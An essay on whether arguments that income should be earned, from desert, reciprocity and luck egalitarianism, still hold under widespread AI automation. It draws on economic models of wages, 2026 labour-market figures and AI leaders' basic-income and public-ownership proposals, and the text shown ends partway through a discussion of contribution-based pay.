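# Does the moral case for earned income survive widespread AI automation?

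## What it means to say that income should be earned

In most countries, people of working age live mainly on pay from their own job or a family member's. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, describes paid employment as the main way people have traditionally gained purchasing power. Many people also think this arrangement is fair. In their view, someone who works has a claim to income that is not shared by someone who could work but chooses not to.

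Philosophers give three kinds of argument that income should be earned. These are based on what workers deserve, what people owe each other in return for shared benefits, and the difference between choice and luck. All three developed in economies that needed a great deal of human labour. If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of that labour, the arguments may no longer apply, or may apply to far fewer people, and a society that still divided its income according to them would need some other justification.

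### Earned income, ownership and transfers

Earned income is pay for work, such as a wage, a salary or a plumber's fee. Income from ownership includes rent, interest and dividends. Transfers are payments that a government or another person makes without receiving work or property in exchange, such as child benefit or a monthly cheque from a parent. A nurse with a salary, a few shares and two small children may receive all three kinds of income in the same month.

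The lines between pay for work, returns on capital and transfers are blurry. A café owner's profit is partly pay for her hours behind the counter and partly a return on the money she invested. A state pension looks like a transfer, though many pensioners regard it as deferred wages.

No modern society ties all income to work. Landlords and shareholders collect without working, and transfers support children and people too ill for a job, usually without much moral complaint. So the belief that income should be earned is narrower than it sounds. It concerns adults who could work, and what they may expect from the common product if they do not. (Whether the owners of AI systems have a better claim than the idle is a separate dispute.)

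### The moral claim and the incentive claim

People who defend the link between work and income often treat two different claims as one. The incentive claim is that without wages, too few people would clean offices or drive night buses. The moral claim is that people who work ought to receive more than people who could work but do not, even if paying them more changed nobody's behaviour.

The moral claim that people deserve income for their work is separate from the claim that income gives them an incentive to work. Suppose a river floods, and half the residents of a street spend the night filling sandbags while the other half watch from their windows. A month later, a stranger sends the street a gift of money. The gift can't produce any more sandbags, yet many people would feel that the residents who filled them should get more of it. The incentive claim can also hold without the moral one.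 A hospital on a remote island pays a premium to attract a doctor, and people can understand why without believing that island doctors deserve more than city doctors.

The incentive claim depends on a need for people's work. Once a machine does a job as well as a person and for less money, paying a person to do it produces nothing extra, so the claim weakens even without a philosophical objection. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks something similar could happen to a whole economy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that if AI does most cognitive tasks far better than people and growth becomes very fast, the key challenge "won't be incentivizing growth" but finding a way for everyone to share in it.

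Until then, the incentive claim still applies. If a government paid everyone a comfortable income while it still needed their labour, people might leave necessary jobs, and the tax revenue that funds the payments might fall. In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, the philosopher Katharina Nieswandt (2020) lists this outcome as one of three dystopias among the standard predictions about basic income. It is a serious objection to paying such an income too early, but it gives no reason to think that workers are more deserving, and it lapses once their labour is no longer needed. The moral claim does not automatically lapse at that point, so it is the claim to test.

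The claim that income should be earned has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version holds only that a worker should end up with more than an able person who does not work. The stronger version holds that an able person who does not work has no claim to a share of what society produces, except perhaps relief from destitution. A flat payment to everybody is compatible with the weaker version, because workers receive their wages on top of it. Opponents of such payments usually have the stronger version in mind, which is harder to defend.

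### Three accounts of why work earns income

Desert is a person's claim to something because of what they did or are. The desert account holds that workers merit their pay because of what they contributed, how hard they tried or what they put up with. For example, a cook who worked a double shift merits a share of the night's takings that a cook who stayed at home does not. The account depends on people contributing. Even those who would reward effort or hardship regardless of the result usually have useful effort in mind, and few of them would pay a man for digging holes and filling them in again.

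Reciprocity is the principle that those who share in the benefits of cooperation should make a fair contribution in return. A flatmate who eats the shared dinners but never cooks or washes up is free riding, taking the benefits of other people's work while declining to do his share. The factual premise here is that the non-worker burdens others. His flatmates have to cook his food and wash his plates. If a machine did all the cooking and washing up, his idleness would not burden them. They might still dislike it, but they could no longer complain that he leaves them extra work.

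Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when they come from unchosen luck and acceptable when they come from choice. On this view, if two sisters have the same job offer and one takes it full time while the other works half the week and surfs for the rest, the surfer has no complaint about her smaller income. She would have one if illness had kept her at home. This reasoning defends earned income only if income actually follows choice. Where no job is on offer, or where pay depends on talents and timing that nobody picked, we can infer little about a person's choices from a low income.

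Each account thus combines a moral principle with a claim about how work operates, and automation challenges the claim about work, though perhaps not equally in each account. AI could remove the burden that an idle person places on others while a few people's contributions still matter a great deal. In that case, reciprocity would stop applying before desert did. A moral principle can also remain true when the claim about work is false. For example, the principle that flatmates should share the washing-up can be true even in a flat where there is none to do, but it then doesn't determine who should get dinner.

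### How much automation

The answer depends on how far AI replaces paid work, and three cases are enough to organise the discussion.

| Case | What AI does | What wages do |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation | Many paid tasks | Still support most people, directly or through their families |
| Near-full automation | Most tasks | Support few people |
| Full automation | Everything that production requires | Production needs no human labour, though some people may still choose to work |

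Most public proposals instead distinguish future scenarios by their level of unemployment. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (a separate page from Amodei's essay of the same title) introduces a policy framework for the United States, with responses to unemployment of roughly 5%, of 10%, and at unprecedented levels. For 5%, Anthropic recommends training grants, wage insurance and wider access to investment accounts, and for 10%, mainly larger unemployment benefits. Basic income appears only in the last scenario, as one possibility among several.

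Both of the numbered scenarios fall well inside partial automation, since nine in ten workers would still have a job. The unprecedented scenario might too. US unemployment peaked at about a quarter of the labour force in the 1930s, so a rate of 30% would break the record but leave most workers employed. Unemployment could also stay low under near-full automation. Anthropic warns that people may keep their jobs while the pay and security of those jobs decline. If that went far enough, nearly everybody could still be working for pay that hardly anybody could live on.

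None of this is certain to happen. Nieswandt doubts automation will end the need for work, because firms in a competitive market usually gain more by expanding production than by laying people off, and this held during earlier waves of technology. Amodei thinks AI may differ from those technologies because it substitutes for human thinking in general, but he calls lasting and significant job loss only "a decent possibility". Someone who agrees with Nieswandt can still ask what would follow if she were wrong, and partial automation raises some of the same difficulties in a milder form.

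### Basic income, guaranteed income and guaranteed jobs

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, without a means test or work requirement. The Basic Income Earth Network, which promotes discussion of the idea, uses a similar definition (given on its website beside Knight's 2026 article *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). Nieswandt also requires the payment to cover basic needs, and treats anything less as a top-up to some other income. A yearly payment of $1,000, which would leave almost everyone as dependent on wages as before, could count as a UBI under the network's definition but not under Nieswandt's.

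A guaranteed income is regular unconditional cash for a selected group, for example poor families in one city. Most experiments that newspapers describe as UBI trials are trials of a guaranteed income. A job guarantee is a public promise of a paid job to anyone eligible who wants one. It ties income to work, creating the work if necessary, while a UBI separates the two, at least up to the size of the payment. If the claim that income should be earned survives automation, it counts in favour of a job guarantee, but if it fails, defenders of a job guarantee have to argue from the benefits of work other than pay.

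### Why the question is live in 2026

Several heads of AI companies now say publicly that wages may not be enough. In his essay of 10 June, reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei writes that if AI permanently drives down the demand for labour, "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force" will likely be necessary. He suggests a UBI funded by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax, and mentions capital accounts for everyone as another option. But he calls enduring job displacement undesirable and dangerous, and thinks people's need for meaning and purpose ultimately matters more than the money. Anthropic likewise states that "There is dignity in work" and that financial support alone will not be enough.

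Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, long supported cash payments but has since moved towards ownership. According to Knight's summary of a spring 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, Altman said he no longer thought fixed payments alone were enough, and argued for public wealth funds or "universal basic compute". He had raised the compute idea on a podcast in 2024, where, TechSpot reports, he wondered about a future in which "everybody gets a slice of GPT-7's compute". Each person would get a share of the computing power behind a later OpenAI model, which they could use, resell or give away. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen, which Senator Bernie Sanders's office quotes with approval in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. OpenAI calls its policy ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

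The current proposals for public ownership of AI companies would pay people far less than the wages they might one day have to replace. Sanders introduced a bill in June that would give the public half of the biggest AI companies and pay each American about $1,000 a year. Munis (2026), in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, reports that Altman agreed with Sanders about public equity but would not support 50%. By July Altman was suggesting 5%, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. On Sanders's own assumptions about share values and dividends, 5% would pay each person about $100 a year. Nobody could live on either sum, though the shares might become far more valuable in an economy that AI runs.

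Elon Musk promises the most. In an April post quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he called "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" the best answer to unemployment caused by AI, and predicted that an abundance of goods from AI and robots would prevent inflation. The basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, allowed that this was possible but called it wishful thinking. At the White House in September, Musk again forecast an "age of abundance" with a high income for all. He added that everyone would have better medical care than he has. When a reporter called out that they would not if they had no job, he replied that jobs have always changed (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). He also argued there that AI would raise the demand for human labour (Hilotin,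 2026, *Elon Musk*). If it does, it is hard to see why a country would need the cheques as an answer to unemployment.

These statements come from people who sell AI, so they are poor evidence about how much work it will replace, but they do show that income without work has become a mainstream proposal. Mureithi raises the suspicion that a guaranteed payment could win public acceptance of disruption while ownership stays with a few people. In the terms set out above, Amodei and Musk are proposing transfers and Altman is proposing income from ownership, and neither kind of income would be earned.

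### What experiments can contribute

Experiments with unconditional cash, and in a few places guaranteed jobs, can test the factual premises of moral arguments about income. One such argument holds that a UBI is wrong because it is unfair to live off other people's work when one could contribute, and a UBI would lead large numbers of people to do so. The second premise is a prediction that an experiment can test. Mureithi describes a study by the research organisation OpenResearch in which about 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than a comparison group. This result counts against the prediction, at least for payments of that size and length, but it has no bearing on whether living off others is unfair. Someone who objects to even one person choosing to live off others can accept the finding without changing their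 view, and so can someone who thinks nobody has a duty to work.

Even as tests of fact, the experiments are limited because they differ from the policy itself. Nieswandt complained in 2020 that hardly any had tried a payment that was universal, regular and large enough to live on. Finland's payment was below the poverty line. A trial in rural India met all three conditions, but it paid $7.50 a month to people who had previously had no public safety net, so it shows little about replacing a rich country's welfare system. Participants also know that the payments will stop, and few people would give up a job for a temporary income.

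Automation adds a difficulty that better funding would not solve. Someone who receives cash in a trial today lives among neighbours who still work, in an economy that still needs them to, and can usually find a job when the payments end. None of this would be true under near-full automation. A trial can show how people use extra money when work is available and most others are working, but researchers can only infer from it how people would live, and how they would regard one another, if hardly anyone had a job.

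## How automation changes what work pays

The number of people who could still live on wages in an automated economy depends on what an hour of their work would be worth to an employer. Economists have a standard account of how that value sets pay, and several have extended it to an economy where AI can do almost everything.

### How competition sets a wage

Suppose a bakery sells all the bread it bakes. The first baker adds bread worth $40 an hour. A second adds $30, because the two share an oven, a third adds $22, and a fourth would add $15. If bakers cost $20 an hour, the owner hires three, because a fourth would add less than his wage. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more unit of labour, with everything else unchanged, and a firm keeps hiring until the value of that output falls to the wage. If bakers earned only $12, bakeries would want to hire more of them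 than there are, and would outbid one another until pay rose to what the last baker adds.

Actual wages differ from what this account predicts. An employer with no local rivals can pay less, and some jobs pay more than the minimum their holders would accept, a surplus economists call a job rent. The account also only predicts what competing employers will pay and doesn't settle whether workers deserve their marginal product.

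A small model shows what automation can do to the wage. Economists often write output as

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is overall productivity and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. Let K and L both be 100. Output is then 100 × A, and the marginal product of labour works out at (1 − a) × A. If a is 0.4 and A is 1, output is 100 and a 101st worker would add about 0.6, so the wage is 0.6. The hundred workers earn 60 between them, which makes the labour share (the fraction of total income paid for work) 60%.

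Automation raises a because machines take over more of the work people did. The table shows what happens if a rises to 0.9, first with a modest gain in productivity and then with a large one.

| Case | a | A | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.4 | 1 | 100 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Automation, modest gain | 0.9 | 2 | 200 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Automation, large gain | 0.9 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 10% |

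The labour share falls to 10% in both automated cases, but the wage falls by two thirds in one and rises by two thirds in the other. The wage breaks even at A = 6. Above that, workers become richer in absolute terms, but the owners of capital gain far more. Investment can also restore the wage: with A still at 2, raising K from 100 to about 340 would bring it back to 0.6, though the labour share would stay at 10%. The hundred workers work the same hours with the same skill in all these cases.

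### The ceiling that machines put on pay

This formula can't describe full automation, because without labour its output is zero. Once machines can do a job entirely by themselves, the most an employer will pay a person to do it depends only on what the machine costs. If a machine does a task as well as a person for $2 an hour, no employer will pay a person more than $2 an hour, even if the person is as skilled as ever and the employer is making record profits.

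A wage of $2 would not necessarily mean destitution, because it might buy a lot if machines also made food and clothing very cheap. It would buy less of anything machines cannot make more of, such as city land.

### The tasks left for people

Most jobs are bundles of tasks, and AI rarely takes over the whole bundle at once. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the best-known model of this process in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). They treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which firms give to people or to machines, whichever costs less. (In the simplest version of such a model, a in the formula above is just the fraction of tasks that machines do.)

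If an insurer automates the reading of claim forms, the clerks who read them must compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. But claims also become cheaper to process, so the insurer may sell more policies and need more people to phone customers and settle disputes, which pushes wages up. It may also need people for new tasks, such as auditing the machine's decisions. Wages fall when the machine displaces many people but saves little money, for instance because it is only slightly cheaper than the clerks.

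Acemoglu and Restrepo later looked for these effects in data. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), they found that industrial robots substantially disrupted local labour markets, and that the displacement of workers from tasks accounts for a material share of US wage inequality. So for some workers, new tasks did not fully make up for lost ones, even though the machines were far less capable than today's AI.

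Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, extend this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs for each. Machines can do the tasks below a threshold that rises over time, and the rest still need people. The tasks are complements, so more of one is a poor replacement for another. For example, extra diagnoses don't make up for a lack of people to wash patients.

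At low levels of automation, wages rise as more tasks are automated, because machines make the economy more productive and workers are still needed for the remaining tasks. Past a certain point, there are too many workers for the tasks that remain. Some of them do work that machines also do, and pay falls to the cost of using a machine for it. This can happen well before full automation. Investment counteracts this, because enough new machines can take over the automated tasks completely and make human labour scarce again. Whether wages rise or fall depends on whether automation or capital accumulation is faster.

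Their simulations cover four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Complexity has no upper limit, and some tasks always need people | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise at first, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within five years | Collapse sooner |
| Burst of automation | AI takes many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover |

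*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's own summary of the work, puts output growth at about 2% a year in the first scenario and up to ten times that rate in the two AGI scenarios. Wages thus collapse while output booms. The burst of automation is the hard case for policy because a government could not easily tell during the wage slump whether wages would recover.

Korinek and Suh accept the common reply that technology has always created new jobs, but not that the small tasks inside those jobs are new. Prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for AI, was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before. A machine that can do all the old tasks can therefore do the new jobs made out of them as soon as those jobs appear. This seems right for full automation, but under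 partial automation technology can still create new jobs for people.

### Pay when AI can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what people would earn in the long run if AI could do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Food and energy production, logistics and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality, design and the arts may be supplementary. Restrepo discloses that he sits on an Anthropic advisory council.

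In his model, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. The number of people is limited, so an economy that relied on them for anything essential would stop growing when it reached that limit. Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, output changes from a product of labour and machines to the sum of what compute makes and what people make. Wages then stop following growth, because a new machine adds its own output but no longer makes each worker more productive, as it would in the formula with K and L.

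A person's wage then equals the value of the compute needed to replace them. If replacing an hour of an accountant's work would take four units of compute, and each unit could earn $5 elsewhere, the accountant can earn $20 an hour. The wage stays above zero because each hour the accountant works frees four units for other uses. People in supplementary jobs that firms haven't automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise firms would have automated those jobs too.

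In the model, cheaper AI hurts a worker when the compute needed for their work falls relative to the compute needed for other work. If the accountant's work came to need two units instead of four, and nothing else changed, the wage would fall to $10. If all work came to need half as much compute, each unit would produce twice as much and be worth $10, so the accountant would still earn $20.

The labour share, however, falls to zero, because compute keeps growing and the human contribution does not. Restrepo roughly estimates the capacity of a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, that of all present computers together at 10^21, and what may be possible in the long run at 10^54. Eight billion brains at the lower estimate come to about 10^26, so by this crude measure humanity still has tens of thousands of times the capacity of its machines. At 10^54, the human contribution would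 be negligible, and so would labour's share of income.

Workers can still earn a decent wage when labor's share of income is near zero, and Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, their output would be worth what they used to earn. In an efficient economy, such a move can't raise total output, so the group must already be adding at least that much where it is. Competitive employers pay workers what they add, so their wages must be at least as high as before.

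The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and data centres would bid for both. Restrepo concedes that the argument for wages then fails, though he expects AI to expand the supply of such resources. The guarantee would cover only the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources, so people who own none of these resources could still end up worse off. The same assumption helps explain why Korinek and Suh, who use a similar task model, find that wages collapse. Their workers start with high wages because they have machinery to work with. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy in which people produce everything by skill alone, so they have no such advantage to lose.

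Even where the guarantee holds, it covers workers only as a group. If computing power is what limits automation, AI takes over tasks gradually and people have time to move to other work. If automation instead depends on sudden software breakthroughs, some workers lose income abruptly, while others, whose tasks AI cannot yet do, earn large premiums for a few years. Once AI can do every task that uses a particular skill, the premium for that skill disappears and pay drops to the cost of replacing the worker with AI.

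Whatever happens to wages, a falling labour share moves income from labour, which everyone has, to capital, which few people own. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that each person has only one brain but can accumulate and inherit capital without limit. In the US, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. Growiec et al. expect the income share of physical capital, such as computers and robots, to approach 100% if AI can do all essential work.

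### Reasons why wages might hold up

These gloomy results depend on machines being able to do almost everything at a finite cost, and physical work may be an exception. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that activities people find effortless, such as seeing or walking over rough ground, take a great deal of computation. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this difference between physical and mental work to Restrepo's equations and finds that physical bottlenecks can keep labour's share of income above zero even if computing power grows without limit. Plumbers and care workers would then be in short supply. But the result shows only that this could happen, because nobody has yet estimated how much more expensive physical tasks are to automate than mental ones. Growiec and colleagues think a shortage of robots may benefit manual workers only temporarily. Displaced office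 workers would also look for manual jobs, which would hold down pay.

Comparative advantage, an idea from the economist David Ricardo, gives another reason for hope. Even if AI is better at everything, an hour of computing spent on one job is unavailable for another, so it may pay to leave some work to people. Suppose an hour on a server is worth $100 in drug research, and teaching a pupil for an hour would use a tenth of a server hour. Replacing a human tutor then costs $10, so the tutor can find work by charging less than that. If data centres multiply and the server hour falls to $20, the tutor's limit falls to $2. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason to expect that people could find some paid work, but the wage might not be enough to live on. Restrepo adds that people are not even guaranteed particular jobs of their own, because when one trading partner is vastly larger, it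 makes both goods and its costs determine the price.

Some buyers may want a person to do the work. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society reserves for people, such as priest and judge. In their model, enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when machines were technically able to do everything. Restrepo doubts that people would pay any price for the human touch. He imagines an AI therapist as skilled as the world's best and available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a person.

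His example is persuasive when the patient wants to get better and the therapist is a means to that. It is weaker when people are paying partly for a human presence. A congregation that wants a priest who shares its faith, or a fan who wants to watch people play football, would not accept a better machine. Improvements in AI do not lower the ceiling on pay for that kind of work, so this is the most durable of the three reasons. It is unknown how many people could live from such work. The number would depend on how much the owners of compute, who would have most of the income, chose to spend on it.

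### Where things stand in late 2026

AI can already do a substantial part of the remote work that clients pay for. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

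A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is very fast, but it does not mean the price of freelance work has fallen to the price of computing. A client who gives AI a project does not know in advance whether it will be among the 41% or the 59%. The savings have to cover checking the work and, more often than not, paying someone to redo it. The index also leaves out work that has to be done in person.

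Headlines about AI and jobs rely mostly on one private count, by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and adds up the job cuts that US employers announce. The firm counted 75,321 announced cuts in November, up 71% from October, and 692,510 so far in 2026, down 41% from the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers cited AI as a reason for 20,992 of the November cuts and for 142,393, or about a fifth, of this year's (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). In all of 2025, they cited it for 54,836 (IANS, *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026*, 2026).

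The firm records employers' stated reasons for cuts, which nobody checks. A company may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The monthly figures vary widely, from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and back to nearly 21,000, which looks more like a few large announcements than a steady change in what machines can do. Some of the announced cuts may never happen. The count also excludes vacancies that companies never advertise, freelancers who lose clients, and workers who keep their jobs on worse pay. Even at face value, this year's AI cuts amount to less than one in a thousand of the US labour force.

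Official statistics give a steadier picture of employment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that put unemployment in the United States at 4.0% in November. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job have one and firms can find few others to hire. But the labour force shrank by a million over the year, and that figure does not show whether people retired, gave up looking for work, or were missing because of lower immigration. Hourly wages rose 3% while prices rose 3.7%, so an average hour of work bought slightly less than a year before, though one would expect it to buy more if employers were desperate for workers.

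The economy as a whole is clearly only partly automated. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), an automated copy of the official figures, reports that 59.3% of adults are employed and that pay in private firms averages $38.10 an hour. Research on AI's effects so far is mixed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a finding that, in the years before generative AI, European employment grew where exposure to AI was greater, mainly in higher-skilled occupations. Growiec and colleagues cite work by Minniti and others finding that AI development lowered the labour share across European regions. Both findings could be true, since employment can grow while profits grow faster.

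The American figures resemble the models most closely on the labour share. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That series covers businesses outside farming. It begins in 1947, according to Nordqvist's *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (2026). A broader measure from the Commerce Department stood at 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) calculates that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

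AI cannot be the main cause of this decline, because most of it happened between 2000 and the arrival of chatbots. Economists have also blamed offshoring, weaker unions and the growing dominance of a few large firms. The productivity figures don't yet show a boom either. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, close to the average since the 1940s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. American workers produced more per hour, but each hour's pay bought less. This is also the pattern in the middle row of the first table, on a far smaller scale, although a year of high inflation could produce it without AI.

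## Pay as a reward for contribution

In an automated economy, wages could fall by two thirds even if people worked as long and as skilfully as before. Whether that would be unfair depends partly on what pay is for. In the most popular form of the desert account, pay is a reward for contribution, so workers deserve income in proportion to what they add to the common product. Competing employers pay workers roughly what they add. If this account is right, competitive wages are therefore roughly fair, and workers who start to add less deserve less.

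### The parts of a desert claim

A claim of desert involves a person, something the person deserves, and a basis for deserving it. When people think a nurse deserves a bonus for keeping a ward open during an epidemic, the basis is what she did. They would find it odd to add that she deserves it because her hospital is in a rich city, since that is not a fact about her. In *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, the philosopher Evan Behrle calls this restriction the Aboutness Principle: a person can deserve something on some basis only to the extent that the basis is about that person.

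People also use "deserve" for claims that depend on existing rules. If a contract promises a salesman 5% commission, his colleagues may say he deserves the 5%, meaning only that he has met the conditions. The claim that matters here can't depend on existing rules, because it is supposed to be a reason for writing the contract one way rather than another. Deserving something is also often different from having a right to it. *Desert or dignity?* (Napoletano, 2024) gives the examples of a child who may have a right to an inheritance without deserving it and a hardworking employee who may deserve a raise without having a right to it. Desert under existing rules could survive any amount of automation, since governments and employers can always write new rules, but it can't help them decide what those rules should be.

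### The contribution account at its strongest

Behrle traces the account in economics to John Bates Clark, whose book *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899) presented competitive wages as equal to what labour itself creates. A century later, the political philosopher David Miller defended pay by contribution in *Principles of Social Justice*. The reasoning is that an economy exists, roughly, to benefit the people in it, so a worker's contribution is the benefit her work brings to others. The price of the extra output is only a rough measure of that benefit, since an hour's tutoring fetches more from rich parents than from poor ones, even if the poor child learns more. The account doesn't depend on capitalism, because a socialist economy with a labour market could pay people by contribution too.

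The boldest version is the Just Deserts Theory, which the economist N. Gregory Mankiw proposes in *Spreading the Wealth Around* (2010). It holds that people should get what they deserve, and that those who contribute more deserve more. Under idealised competition, employers pay each worker the value of her marginal product, so one might conclude, he writes, that each person receives her just deserts. On this view, a high earner has a right to her income whether or not it encourages anybody to work harder.

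His evidence is that few people resent the millions that Steven Spielberg or J. K. Rowling earned, but many resent a chief executive who fills the board with cronies, or a banker whose firm survived only because the government bailed it out. *Defending the One Percent* (Mankiw, 2013) adds a thought experiment in which an entrepreneur in a perfectly equal society invents a product and becomes much richer than everyone else. If the equal society was acceptable and the product made everybody better off, it is hard to say what is wrong with the resulting inequality.

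He also argues from the freedom to leave. If any group may leave society and live by its own time and talents, a division of income will last only when no group could do better alone. Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that, as an economy grows large, the divisions that meet this condition narrow to those a competitive market would produce. But this argument seems to be about bargaining strength. A group that could live well alone can demand a lot from everyone else, regardless of what it has done for them.

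Actual pay also differs from the ideal. *Just Deserts?*, an essay on earnings in the United States, disputes the wage theory behind Mankiw's argument and points to differences in bargaining power. Mankiw wants higher taxes on people who profit by harming bystanders. He also accepts programmes for the poor because, he argues, most people want less poverty but would rather someone else paid to reduce it. A defender of pay based on contribution can accept all this and still think the standard is right, so the more serious objections are to the standard itself.

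### Who made what

Suppose two people lift a beam onto a roof, a job worth $100. If either of them goes home, the beam stays on the ground, so each has a marginal product of $100. Their contributions add up to $200, but there is only $100 to share.

Amartya Sen raised the general problem in a 1982 essay, which Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014) quotes at length. He argued that marginal products help a firm decide how to use additional resources but do not show how much each resource produced. Someone who uses them to measure each resource's share of the output "confounds the marginal impact with total contribution".

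Economists can reply that marginal products often add up to total output. If doubling every input exactly doubles output (constant returns to scale), then paying each unit of labour and capital its marginal product uses up exactly the whole output. In the small model of the previous section, before automation, 100 workers added 0.6 each and 100 units of capital added 0.4 each, which adds up to the total output of 100. The beam example does not have constant returns, because doubling the number of lifters raises output from nothing to $100.

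But marginal products can add up to total output without showing who made what. In that model, removing all the workers would cut output from 100 to zero, and so would removing all the capital. Labour and capital are therefore in the same position as the two lifters. The workers' 60 doesn't reflect this because it is the output lost by removing one worker, multiplied by a hundred.

Behrle thinks the account can survive Sen's objection. Its defenders need only a measure of how important each worker was as a cause, and he considers the difference a worker makes a reasonable one. They don't have to claim that one worker created a particular chair in a furniture factory. He accepts that when two inputs are both necessary, each contributes the whole output. The two lifters then have equal claims and can split the money.

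That is easy when both people do the same thing. When they do different things, defenders need a rule that turns overlapping claims into shares. In *Defending the One Percent?*, the philosopher Peter Baumann (2014) lists three unsolved problems for Mankiw: choosing the criteria for desert, measuring desert, and finding such a rule.

One candidate measure of contribution is the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds across every order in which the group could form. Thomas Mulligan, another defender of pay by contribution, illustrates it with a capitalist who owns some tools and two identical workers. The tools and the workers produce nothing without each other. With the tools, the first worker to join makes $10 worth of goods and the second adds $7. Averaged over the six possible orders, the capitalist's contribution is $9 and each worker's is $4, which adds up to the $17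 they produce. Their marginal products would be $17, $7 and $7, or $31 in all. Nobody could do this calculation for a whole economy, and Behrle points out that many of the orders would make no sense. An investment bank's analyst, for example, could not have done that job as the first or even the thousandth person in the economy.

Behrle's own objection is that, although each worker makes a measurable difference, much of that difference may not be due to her. Suppose a hundred people build a house that multiplies whatever they put in it by a hundred, and the house would still have been built if any one of them had stayed away. Ninety-nine of them then put in one bushel of wheat each, which becomes 100, and the last puts in ten, which become 1,000. Judged by marginal product, she deserves ten times as much as any of the others. But most of her 1,000 bushels depend on a house that all of them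 built, and because no single builder was necessary, nobody's marginal product includes the building.

In a real economy, the division of labour plays the part of the house. The analyst's spreadsheets would be worth nothing without the people who run the power stations and the phone network. Behrle argues that the builders, as well as benefiting from the house, helped to produce every bushel that came out of it, so they have a claim on part of her harvest. This is his reply to the objection that the house multiplied everyone's wheat equally, which would leave ten to one a fair split. By his reckoning, honouring the builders' claim makes the distribution only about half as unequal. He concludes that contribution cannot justify very large differences in pay, though it might still justify modest ones.

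On the other side, Mulligan cites psychological experiments to show that nearly everyone thinks rewards should match what people put in. But Behrle says the games in these experiments almost never let players make more together than they could in total by working separately. The experiments therefore show what people think is fair in the one situation where the attribution problem does not arise.

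### Talent that nobody deserves

John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that nobody deserves to have been born with greater talents than others. The economist Robert Solow made a similar complaint about Mankiw in a passage in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*. Solow wrote that being born gorgeous, smart or tall can raise the market value of a person's marginal product, but not what she deserves.

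Height is an awkward example for Mankiw. He cites research that links an extra inch to 1 to 2% higher earnings, and uses it to embarrass utilitarians, whose theory would favour a tax on tall people. But if customers buy more from tall sales staff, those staff contribute more, and a defender of the contribution account has to say that they deserve more pay.

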